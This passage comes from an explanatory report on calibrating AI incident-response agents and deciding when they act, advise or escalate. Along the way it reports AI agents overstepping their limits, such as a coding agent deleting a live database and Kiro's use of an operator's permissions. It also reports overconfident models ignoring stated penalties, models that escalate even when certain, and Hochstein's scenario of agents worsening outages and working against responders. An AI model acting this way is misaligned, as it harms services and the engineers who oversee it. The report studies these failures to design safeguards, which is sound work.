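Other researchers use evidence from the agent's behaviour. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a calibrator on features of an agent's whole run. The calibrator had a lower AUROC than XCONF with all four models on AppWorld, but XCONF's developers ran that comparison. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) calibrates confidence in repairs instead of diagnoses, which is useful because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a wrong repair. It uses a formula like Platt scaling's, but with several inputs, fitted on 2,000 past actions and their outcomes.

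### How a good average hides the danger

Suppose 75% of a service's incidents are familiar and an agent diagnoses 95% of them correctly. The other 25% are new, and it diagnoses only 35% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. If it states 80% confidence every time, then over 400 incidents its confidence would match its overall accuracy, but it would correctly diagnose 285 of the 300 familiar incidents and only 35 of the 100 new ones.

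| | Incidents | Correct | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 300 | 285 | 95% | 80% | 15 points too low |
| New | 100 | 35 | 35% | 80% | 45 points too high |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% | 80% | None |

All 400 diagnoses fall into one bin, where the 80% confidence matches the accuracy, so the ECE is zero. If the team measured the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for familiar and new incidents, the weighted average would be 0.225. The new incidents are a quarter of the total but account for 65 of the 80 errors, so an engineer who trusted the diagnoses of new incidents would be wrong 65% of the time.

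*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a rival method for agents that looked well calibrated largely because its forecasts clustered near the average success rate.

One improvement is to calibrate flagged and unflagged incidents separately. A novelty detector that catches 60% of new incidents and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would flag 75 of the 400 incidents. The agent would be right about 47% of those, compared with 88% of the other 325, so stating 47% and 88% is much more useful than stating 80% throughout. But the detector misses 40 new incidents, which now get 88% confidence although the agent is right about only 35% of them. Many of those 40 are likely to be look-alikes, so calibration that is better on average can make the agent more overconfident about the most dangerous cases.

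The team can find this error only by recording, after each investigation, whether the incident turned out to be new, and then calculating accuracy for all the new incidents, including those the detector didn't flag.

### When conditions change

A correction fitted on past incidents reflects the mix of incidents at that time. If new failures rose from 25% to 50% of incidents in the example, overall accuracy would fall to 65% even though the agent got no worse at either kind, and the constant 80% would be 15 points too high.

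Researchers have known for years that calibration degrades when data change, even where accuracy partly holds up, a finding that *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits to Ovadia and colleagues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models such as spam filters, gives an example in which expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly.

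Confidence corrections fitted in advance may not help when the inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the expected calibration error under heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes to images, corrected models could be worse calibrated than uncorrected ones.

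*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports the most extreme result. It used probes to estimate whether a video model had seen enough to answer a question. Expected calibration error was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time at the old threshold and 87% of the time at a threshold chosen for the benchmark. The probe's scores were still informative, and only their scale was wrong. Fixing the scale required labels from the benchmark, and a team facing a new kind of failure doesn't yet have labels for it.

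If the agent's overall accuracy is all that has changed, a small correction may be enough. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, the odds of a right diagnosis fall from 4 to about 1.86, so the team multiplies the odds for every confidence value by 1.86/4. A confidence of 90% (odds of 9) becomes about 81% (odds of 4.2). This works only if right and wrong diagnoses each have the same distribution of confidence values as before. Look-alikes would break that condition by adding wrong diagnoses with unusually high confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also cites a finding that 50 newly labelled examples can restore most of the lost calibration, but a team could take months to collect 50 examples of new failures.

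None of these experiments used incidents, so their figures don't carry over, but a team should expect its corrections to age too.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible causes instead of one cause with a percentage. The team chooses an error rate *α*, such as 10%, and the method promises that the set will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, explain the standard version. For each candidate cause, the method calculates

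*p* = (1 + number of past incidents at least as poorly predicted) / (1 + number of past incidents)

and keeps the cause if *p* is greater than *α*. "Poorly predicted" can simply mean that the model gave the true cause a low probability. The table shows an invented example with 99 past incidents and *α* = 0.1.

| Candidate cause | Model's probability | Past incidents whose true cause got this probability or less | *p* | In the set? |
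|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port exhaustion | 70% | 40 | 0.41 | Yes |
| DNS fault | 25% | 14 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Full disk | 5% | 3 | 0.04 | No |

The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, because a poor model produces larger sets. If a set contains two causes, the engineer also knows what to distinguish next.

But the guarantee applies to the average over all incidents. If 25% of incidents are new failures, the sets could contain the true cause for every familiar incident but only 60% of new ones and still reach 90% overall. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) similarly points out that errors can concentrate in conditions the data rarely cover, even when the average looks fine.

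The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past incidents and the next one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. A failure that a new release makes possible breaks this assumption, because it could not have occurred before the release. Bursts of the same failure also break it.

New failure types cause a second problem even when the incidents are exchangeable. A standard method builds its sets from recorded causes, so the sets can't include a new one. Xie and colleagues prove that the probability that a set contains the true cause is at most 1 minus the probability that the cause is new. If 25% of failures were new, a team that aimed for 90% coverage would have the true cause in its sets between 65% and 75% of the time. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a design for small devices that repair themselves, has this limit because it draws its sets only from causes considered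 in training.

Xie and colleagues add a "joker", a placeholder for any cause not yet in the record. Their test for when to include it is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use for the chance of finding a new species. If 40 of 400 incidents are each the only example of their category, the estimated chance that the next incident will be new is 40/400, or 10%. The joker restores the 90% guarantee for exchangeable incidents, but it must appear in many sets when new incidents look like familiar ones. If a quarter of incidents are new and the data can't distinguish them from familiar ones, at least 60% of all sets must include the joker. An engineer who saw "or something new" that often might start to ignore it.

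Even a change in how the model runs can make its prediction sets contain the right answer less often than promised. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on the same questions while varying the temperature, which controls how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and the precision of its stored numbers, which operators often reduce to save memory. For one combination of settings and a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration had used the same settings. When calibration had used other settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. The effect was mild or reversed for some models and tasks, so a team can't predict it and should repeat the check after any change of settings. If the settings may vary, the team can calibrate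 under each one and use the most cautious threshold.

### Late and disputed labels

Recalibration needs confirmed causes, and engineers may take weeks to confirm the cause of an unfamiliar failure. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) study a method that adjusts *α* as each outcome arrives:

new *α* = old *α* + *γ* × (target error rate − miss)

The miss term is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls how fast the method reacts. With a 10% target and *γ* = 0.02, a miss lowers *α* by 0.018 and makes later sets larger. A success raises *α* by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss. The researchers prove a bound on long-run coverage that allows for a fixed delay. In their simulations, the harm from a delay often depended on how long past errors stayed relevant. A two-week delay may matter little for ageing hardware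 but is long for a service that changes every day.

This method can't make up for a missing joker, the label that stands for any cause not seen before. If 25% of incidents have new causes, the method will keep lowering *α* until every set lists every known cause, and the sets will still miss the true cause in those incidents.

Incident labels also don't arrive after a fixed delay. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that late labels preserve a related guarantee, but only if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Familiar faults usually get a confirmed cause sooner, so early labels make an agent look better than it is. Suppose that after a week the team in the earlier example has confirmed causes for 280 of the 300 familiar incidents and 40 of the 100 new ones. At the usual rates, 280 of those 320 diagnoses are right, so accuracy appears to be 87.5% when it is 80% across all 400. It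 is safer to wait until nearly all the incidents from a given month have labels. If the team can't wait, it can report a range of 70% to 90%, calculated by counting the 80 unlabelled diagnoses first as all wrong and then as all right.

A team may also be unable to follow up every diagnosis. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing which predictions to track and for how long. A simple approach is to fully investigate a random sample of incidents, including any that seemed routine.

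When experts can reasonably disagree about a label, a majority vote hides the disagreement. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated data in which experts split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. Platt scaling fitted to majority votes had an ECE of only 0.7% measured against those votes. Measured against the actual distribution of the experts' answers, its ECE was 9.7%, worse than the 6.3% before any correction. They recommend fitting to the full distribution, and found that using a single expert's label per case worked as well. If seven of ten engineers accept a diagnosis, it should therefore count as 70% correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that ECE doesn't apply to such cases at all.

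In many disputes about incidents, though, one engineer is mistaken. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) estimates how often each labeller errs and corrects for it, which generally takes three or more informative labellers. A team may do better to look for evidence that settles the dispute. It should also check that the engineers really disagree, since "full disk" and "broken clean-up job" can both be correct at different levels of detail.

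The causes of some incidents will never be known, for example because someone restarted the machine before anyone counted its open sockets. The team should record these incidents as undetermined and report how many there are alongside the expected calibration error (ECE). They probably include many of the hardest cases, so leaving them out without comment would make the agent's confidence look more reliable than it is.

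## Deciding whether to act, advise or escalate

Once an agent has a diagnosis, it can carry out the repair, recommend it to an engineer, or escalate and leave the decision to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an escalation costs *E*, counting the engineer's time and the extra minutes of outage, and a wrong repair costs *W*. If the diagnosis has probability *p* of being right, acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when that is at most *E*, which means

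*p* ≥ 1 − *E* / *W*

If a wrong repair is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970, and notes that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clearly above or below the threshold. A team with a 75% threshold therefore needs good calibration around 75% but can ignore the difference between 96% and 99%.

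A wrong repair usually ends in an escalation anyway, so *W* should include *E* as well as the damage. If *W* is four times *E*, for example, the escalation accounts for *E* and the damage for 3*E*. This is why Kalai and colleagues' three-point penalty for a wrong answer also gives a threshold of 75%. If a repair could do no damage, the threshold would be zero, and the agent might as well try it before escalating.

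DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that if an agent's confidence is always too high by the same amount, its effective threshold for acting falls by that amount. An agent that overstates its chances by 20 percentage points and has a threshold of 75% will act on diagnoses that are only 55% likely to be right. Acting on such a diagnosis has an expected loss 1.8 times that of escalating. With a threshold of 95%, the same bias lets through diagnoses that are 75% likely to be right, where the expected loss from acting is 5 times that of escalating.

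### A thousand incidents

This example uses the agent from the previous section, which is right on 95% of familiar incidents and 35% of new ones but always states 80% confidence. It handles 1,000 incidents, 250 of them new. The imperfect novelty check is the earlier detector, which passes 95% of familiar incidents and catches 60% of new ones. Losses are measured in units of one escalation.

| Policy | Escalations | Wrong repairs | Cost if *W* = 4 | Cost if *W* = 20 |
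|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Always escalate | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Escalate new incidents, using a perfect novelty check | 250 | 37.5 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Escalate flagged incidents, using the imperfect check | 187.5 | about 100.6 | 590 | 2,200 |

When a wrong repair has a loss of 4 and escalating has a loss of 1, the rule is to act if confidence is above 75%. The agent states 80% confidence for every incident, so it always acts. This gives a lower average loss than always escalating, but acting on new incidents has an average loss of 2.6. No threshold on the stated confidence can separate new incidents from the others, because it is the same for all of them.

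The imperfect check lowers the cost to 590, achieving a little over half the saving of a perfect check. This assumes that the agent is correct on 35% of the new incidents that the check misses, but many of those are probably look-alikes. If the agent got all 100 missed incidents wrong while its overall accuracy on new incidents stayed the same, the cost would be 730.

The last column shows why copying a policy from one kind of repair to another is risky. The agent is right on about 88% of the incidents that the imperfect check passes, so letting it act on them makes sense only if a wrong repair is less than about eight times as bad as an escalation. If a wrong repair is twenty times as bad, a team with this detector would do better to escalate everything.

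The example also leaves out that the engineer may be wrong and that the agent may be able to learn more before choosing, either of which could change the decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) covers both in a study of small models that hand difficult work to larger ones. If the helper is right with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *q* − *E* / *W*. With an engineer who is right 90% of the time and a loss of 4 for a wrong repair, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

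More evidence is valuable if it could change the decision. Suppose a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right, which is too uncertain to act on, so the agent should escalate, with a loss of 1. One more check has a two-thirds chance of raising the probability to 95% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 20%. The agent would act after a good result, with an expected loss of 0.2, and escalate after a bad one. The check therefore lowers the expected loss from 1 to about 0.47, so it is worth running if it adds a loss of less than about half an escalation. Counting open sockets would add far less than that.

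Shaikh also proves a bound on the extra loss from imperfect decisions. The bound depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate of success is, and Shaikh finds that the method fails mainly when the agent is confident but wrong. A more sophisticated decision rule would therefore do little to help an agent that mistakes an attack for a full disk and is 80% confident.

### When advice is the best choice

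Recommending a repair results in a smaller loss than a full escalation if an engineer can check the recommendation quickly. Suppose a full escalation counts as a loss of 1, a check counts as 0.2, and engineers catch 70% of wrong recommendations. Each wrong recommendation they catch adds a loss of 1 because it leads to an escalation, and each one they miss adds 4.

| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Act | Advise | Escalate |
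|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 35% | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1 |

With these invented figures, the agent should act above about 90%, advise between 58% and 90%, and escalate below 58%. When it escalates, it can hand over the evidence it has gathered but should leave out the probable cause.

The result depends heavily on what share of errors engineers catch. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so assuming that engineers catch 70% may be too generous. If they caught 30%, advice would be the best choice only between about 74% and 78%. In unfamiliar incidents, where errors are probably hardest to catch, a recommendation could easily do more harm than a list of evidence.

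### How models make the decision

Many teams leave the decision to the model by telling it to ask for help when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make this decision. Their four main tasks used records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. The model usually got a hint about how predictable the case was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then predicted the outcome and chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

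The researchers used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. A model with a low threshold acts readily. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. By this estimate, those two would escalate more than half the time even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen3.5 model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53% against 91%). Replacing an agent's model may therefore change how often the agent acts, even if its settings stay the same.

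The researchers also withheld the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on judging whether comments were toxic.

Prompts helped most when they included the costs and the model could reason about them. The table shows how often two models made the better choice when a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation.

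| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. After training on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on a film-recommendation task that was not in its training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but at a cost ratio of four it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught it to apply the threshold rule but did not improve its estimates of its own accuracy. None of the tasks involved operations, and an agent investigating an outage gets no reliable hint about how likely it is to be right.

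Other models' decisions changed little with the penalty for a wrong answer, even when the prompt stated it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain and varied this penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 99%, but the models still answered nearly every question.

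The researchers then applied the threshold in separate software instead of leaving the decision to the models, using the confidence each model had stated. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, in one case from −0.61 to −0.03. The scores were still below zero, which is the score a model would get by always abstaining. A team should therefore put the threshold in ordinary code outside the model, and correct the model's confidence before comparing it with the threshold.

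### Reversibility and reach

A threshold based on the average cost of a wrong repair can be too low for the most costly mistakes. Suppose 99 wrong repairs each cost twice as much as an escalation and one costs 202 times as much. The average is 4 times the cost of an escalation, which gives a threshold of 75%, but the threshold should be 50% for the 99 repairs and 99.5% for the other. A team would struggle to show that an agent meets the higher threshold, since that would take about 600 correct diagnoses in a row, all similar enough to the next incident to count as evidence.

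It is more practical to sort actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much of the service they can affect, which engineers often call the "blast radius". If better means of undoing repairs cut the loss from a wrong one in the earlier example from 4 to 2, an agent that always acted would have a total loss of 400. An agent with a perfect novelty check has the same total when each mistake carries a loss of 4.

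An action with an undo command may still be irreversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for a full restoration: the system must have recorded the earlier state completely, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, ranging from those that only read data to those that no backup can undo, such as sending a message outside the company. The classes in between include actions that the agent can reverse exactly or with a small accepted difference.

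Even a successful restoration can do damage. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased work someone had added since the agent's edit. In production, returning a database to its state at 02:00 would likewise erase every order customers had placed after that time. A safer method checks for later changes first and leaves any conflict to a person.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in the least reversible class. But when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, mostly by approving ones that an AI had suggested, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were less reversible. Since reversibility is this hard to judge on paper, a team should practise undoing each action before letting an agent take it on its own.

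The agent must also be unable to destroy the means of recovery, because a backup it has permission to delete offers little protection against its mistakes. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports a founder's account of a coding agent that deleted his company's live database in nine seconds and left no usable backup. Key systems were down for more than 30 hours.

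Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reversibility and reach in a system called GuardedAct. It simulates each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the service and calculates

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the repair's simulated reach, *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for that incident, and *r* is how easy it is to undo that type of action. Undoing a configuration change has an *r* of 0.90. A restart has an *r* of 0.10 because it can wipe out users' sessions and evidence. GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and escalates the rest. A restart would score 0.10 if it had the largest reach of the proposed repairs, and 0.64 if it had 40% of the largest reach.

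In 500 trials on a test application, a language model that acted without checks degraded 25.6% of healthy services. With GuardedAct the figure was 5.2%, and the system escalated 35% of actions. Raising the required score from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm from 12% to under 2% but increased escalations from 5% to 80%.

The formula measures a repair's reach only against the other repairs proposed for the same incident, so if all of them are dangerous, the least dangerous can still pass. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct may carry out a repair on the wrong service if the simulation shows no harm. GuardedAct limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis but doesn't detect the mistake, and the real fault continues.

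### Three levels of authority

A team can apply these ideas by giving an agent different authority for different actions. Zhao and colleagues define five levels, from software that only scores data to an agent that carries out reversible, pre-approved actions. The table compares the three arrangements that matter most in incident response, with safeguards based on those in their paper.

| Arrangement | Effect of a wrong diagnosis | Safeguards |
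|---|---|---|
| Read-only investigation | Misleads the engineer | Limits on queries, a record of every query, a rule for when to stop |
| Approved repair | Harms the service if the reviewer misses the error | A preview, approval, a tested way to undo the repair |
| Automatic rollback of a recent change | Removes a good change and delays the search for the real cause | A fixed list of actions, a trial on a small share of traffic, a check afterwards, an off switch |

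Read-only access is the safest of the three, but the team has to enforce it properly. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command beginning with SELECT normally just reads data but can also call functions that change it.

Automatic rollback can be reasonable even when nobody knows exactly what went wrong. If errors began a minute after a release, undoing the release is an easy way to test whether it caused them. But rolling back may reopen a security hole that the release fixed, or the older version may not work with newer data. At Anthropic, in the case of the missing tests, Claude judged that it was safe to switch the new feature off again, an engineer asked a colleague to do it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that errors were back to normal. People approved that repair, but a team could reasonably automate one like it.

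Microsoft's *Run modes* documentation for its Azure SRE Agent describes an autonomous mode and a review mode, in which an administrator approves each infrastructure change. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but new incident response plans are autonomous by default. It also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then automating those that engineers consistently approve.

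Twenty correct repairs in a row is a short trial, since an agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of achieving it. More importantly, the proposals that engineers approve every time will mostly be for familiar failures. An unfamiliar failure that resembles one of these would set off the same alert, and the team would already have removed the human check for that alert.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from the team that runs Amazon's Kiro, gives the most detailed account of read-only investigation. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. When a judgement is hard, it asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. When an alarm for stalling responses went off at 2:33 am one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later and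 left the on-call engineer to decide whether to pursue a production bug or escalate a capacity problem.

The company is describing its own practice with its own product, and Somarouthu gives no figure for how often the diagnoses are right. The 96.9% is also a poor measure of risk, because one bad write can do more harm than thousands of reads. Still, the division of work is sensible, and it contrasts with the December outage. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, links that outage to Kiro's use of an operator's permissions, though Amazon disputes this account. The Kiro team's agent now drafts repairs too, but an engineer must review each one.

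### Should agents respond first?

Boris Tane (2026) goes further in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* and proposes that agents answer every alert. He argues that companies designed their alerts, dashboards and rotas around scarce human attention. They set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss small problems that later become outages. An agent can easily investigate thousands of weak signals. Tane wants it to fix what it can, preferably by proposing a code change with the evidence attached, and to page a person only for something "genuinely novel". He is building a product that does this, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but his point about weak signals is good. It supports giving agents more to investigate, which they can do with read-only access.

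Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents. He worries about a complex incident that agents can't resolve but try to repair anyway, making it worse. People then join late and must understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to counteract agents that are still making changes. Hochstein compares this to accidents in which an aircraft's automation behaved in ways its pilots did not expect.

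Hochstein and Tane agree about routine failures but disagree about what an agent will do when it meets a new one, and neither offers measurements. The evidence on overconfidence favours Hochstein, since an agent that mistakes a new failure for a familiar one has no reason to page anyone. Tane's preference for proposed code changes partly addresses this, because someone has to approve each change before it takes effect. But his plan also allows automated fixes, and approval helps only if the reviewer checks the change carefully. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) features the founder of a monitoring company who would put an agent on call today. His 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so it is doubtful that they could judge an unfamiliar repair well at 3 am.

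The engineers may also get worse at the incidents that remain. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that people learn how a service fails by handling routine incidents, and that they will have less practice when they face the hard ones if agents take over the routine ones. Under Shaikh's formula, if engineers' accuracy fell from 95% to 75% and the penalty for a wrong repair stayed at 4, the threshold for acting would fall from 70% to 50%. A team that followed the rule would then hand even more work to the agent because its engineers were out of practice. Having engineers handle some routine incidents would slow this down.

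### When the agent must recognise the new failure itself

Tane's plan is circular in one respect, because people are there to handle the failures that the agent doesn't understand, but the agent decides which failures those are. A separate novelty detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent, and both may well miss a new failure that resembles a familiar one.

A team can partly avoid the problem with rules that don't depend on recognising anything new. At Anthropic, fixed rules trigger the alerts, and the on-call engineer can be paged either by a fixed rule or when Claude judges it necessary. One example rule pages the engineer if errors stay above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release. A similar rule could stop the agent and page someone after one failed repair, or after ten minutes without recovery. People would then arrive before the agent had made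 a long series of changes, which would deal with much of Hochstein's scenario. The rule should run outside the agent and be able to withdraw the agent's permissions.

Such rules work only if the wrong repair leaves visible symptoms. Suppose an attacker's activity fills a disk and processes crash. The agent clears the disk and the crashes stop, so no rule pages anyone, even though the attacker still has access. For alerts that can have a dangerous cause, the team could require a specific check, such as reading the sign-in records, before the agent closes the incident. Such checks cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. The best protection against other dangers is to limit what the agent can change and have an engineer review some of the incidents it closed as routine.

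## Testing whether the system recognises its limits

A team needs to know how an agent behaves on failures it has never seen before letting it change anything. An ordinary accuracy test shows little about this because most of its cases resemble ones the agent already knows, so the team has to create unfamiliar failures on purpose. The table gives a five-step procedure, using port exhaustion in the email service as the example.

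| Step | What the team does | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withhold a failure type | Removes every record of port exhaustion | Finds the cause from direct evidence, or escalates |
| 2. Add a look-alike | Runs port exhaustion and a DNS fault that give the same error | Treats the two differently |
| 3. Damage the evidence | Blocks the socket count, or makes a runbook out of date | Reports the problem and becomes less confident |
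| 4. Make the answer impossible | Removes everything that separates the two causes | Reports that the evidence doesn't suffice and names the missing check |
| 5. Run on live incidents | Gives the agent real alerts but no power to act | Files a diagnosis that the team can check later |

### Withholding failure types and building pairs

If the team withholds only one of the email service's 27 cases of port exhaustion, the agent can still match it to the other 26. The team has to remove all 27, along with any runbook, instruction or worked example that mentions the problem. It should also refit any novelty detector or confidence correction that used those incidents. It can't remove what the language model learned in its original training, but the agent will have that general knowledge in production too.

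A split by date keeps the real mix of new failures, while withholding failure types gives more test cases because each recorded type can be withheld in turn.

Withholding a group of machines is not enough to test how a system handles new types of fault. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) used software to extract diagnostic rules from failures in one deployment of a business system, then tested the rules on a second deployment with the same layout. With the rules, their agent fully solved 35.9% of cases, up from 14.1%. The rules clearly carried over to other machines, but both deployments had the same types of fault, so the result does not show how the agent would handle a new type.

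The next step is to pair each withheld failure with a familiar one that sets off the same alert. An agent should pass a pair only if it names the cause of the familiar failure and either finds the cause of the withheld one or escalates it. If the familiar cause were always a DNS fault, an agent that answered "DNS fault" every time would get half the cases right but pass none of the pairs. To check that a pair is hard enough, the team can show an engineer only the alert and the first error message from each failure. If the engineer can tell the two failures apart, the pair is too easy.

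Public data sets contain few such pairs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most existing cases the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom. An agent could therefore find the fault in those cases by picking the service with the most prominent symptom.

One public problem shows how a fault that resembles another can mislead agents. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents diagnose and repair faults in running applications. In this problem, a simulated disk fault makes some data reads fail. The agents all blamed the application's error-handling code, and none proposed checking the disk. They might have scored full marks on a problem where that code was at fault, so the team needs both problems in the pair.

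### Damaged and insufficient evidence

In the third step, the team runs the same incident twice, once with intact evidence and once with some of it damaged. If the agent is equally confident both times, its confidence probably doesn't depend on the evidence that was damaged.

The test should make some telemetry queries return an error and others return nothing. An empty result is more misleading because it can look like a sign that nothing is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a timeout, a refused request or a query for the wrong period is not evidence that a symptom is absent. Some of the agents that Lu and colleagues studied gave up on a source of evidence after one failed or empty query. Others responded to the missing evidence by inventing a cause that wasn't among the allowed answers.

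The team can make a runbook out of date by changing the test service without updating the text. Suppose the runbook says to check free space on one disk, and the team moves the mail queue to another. An agent that follows the runbook will find plenty of space and rule out a full disk. A better agent will notice that the service no longer writes to that disk.

The fourth step needs cases in which no diagnosis is justified. If the team removes the socket count and any other record that distinguishes port exhaustion from a DNS fault, the best answer is that either is possible and that someone should count the sockets. Each of these cases needs an answerable version with the same alert, because otherwise an agent that never gave a diagnosis would get full marks.

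The people who select these cases shouldn't know the true cause. In their error analysis, Gopal and Krishnan gave an AI agent the correct answer and had it look for evidence leading there. They acknowledge that an agent given the answer can argue for it convincingly from evidence that would not have singled it out. A safer method is to give the data to two engineers who didn't work on the incident and use the case only if neither can settle on a cause.

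The team also has to define what counts as a refusal. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, offers useful rules. Asking for a missing detail before acting counts as abstaining, but silently picking one option doesn't, and neither does adding a warning after the action. A system error doesn't count either, because the agent didn't decide anything. The agent's report format must also allow a refusal. *JustDiag!* (2026) describes a diagnostic system with four possible outcomes: resolved, provisionally resolved, need more evidence, and stalled.

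Many systems seem to report something even when there is nothing to find. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) tested systems that look for the errors behind failures in records of AI agents' work. Fifteen of the 100 records contained no such error. Only one system, a version of Claude Code, often reported this correctly, doing so for 11 of the 15.

### Live incidents without permission to act

Constructed cases can expose particular weaknesses, but only live incidents occur in the proportions the agent would face in production. In a shadow run, the agent receives each alert when the on-call engineer does, investigates with read-only access, and files a diagnosis, a confidence value and a proposed repair. The engineer shouldn't see these before reaching their own diagnosis, because they could influence the label that the team later uses to grade the agent. Hiding a correct diagnosis could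 prolong a serious outage, so a team might let the engineer see the agent's answer during the worst incidents and report those incidents separately.

The team should save the telemetry too, because it may expire before anyone confirms the cause. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, stores each confirmed cause with an archive of the signals available at the time, so it can replay the incident when it changes its agent. It also separates results by type of incident, partly because getting better at diagnosing delays in Kafka, a message system, might make the agent worse at diagnosing problems in Kubernetes, which manages software across groups of machines.

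A shadow run can't show what a proposed repair would have done. Zhao and colleagues therefore grade it below a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm.

### Measuring errors at each level of autonomy

The team should report accuracy separately for familiar and new incidents, and count the wrong diagnoses that the agent was confident enough to act on. It should also report coverage (the share of incidents the agent handles without escalating) and risk (the share of those it gets wrong). A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as a lower confidence threshold lets the agent handle more incidents.

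The table gives four points on an invented curve for 100 incidents, 75 familiar and 25 new. As in earlier examples, the agent is right about roughly 95% of familiar incidents and 35% of new ones, but here its stated confidence varies.

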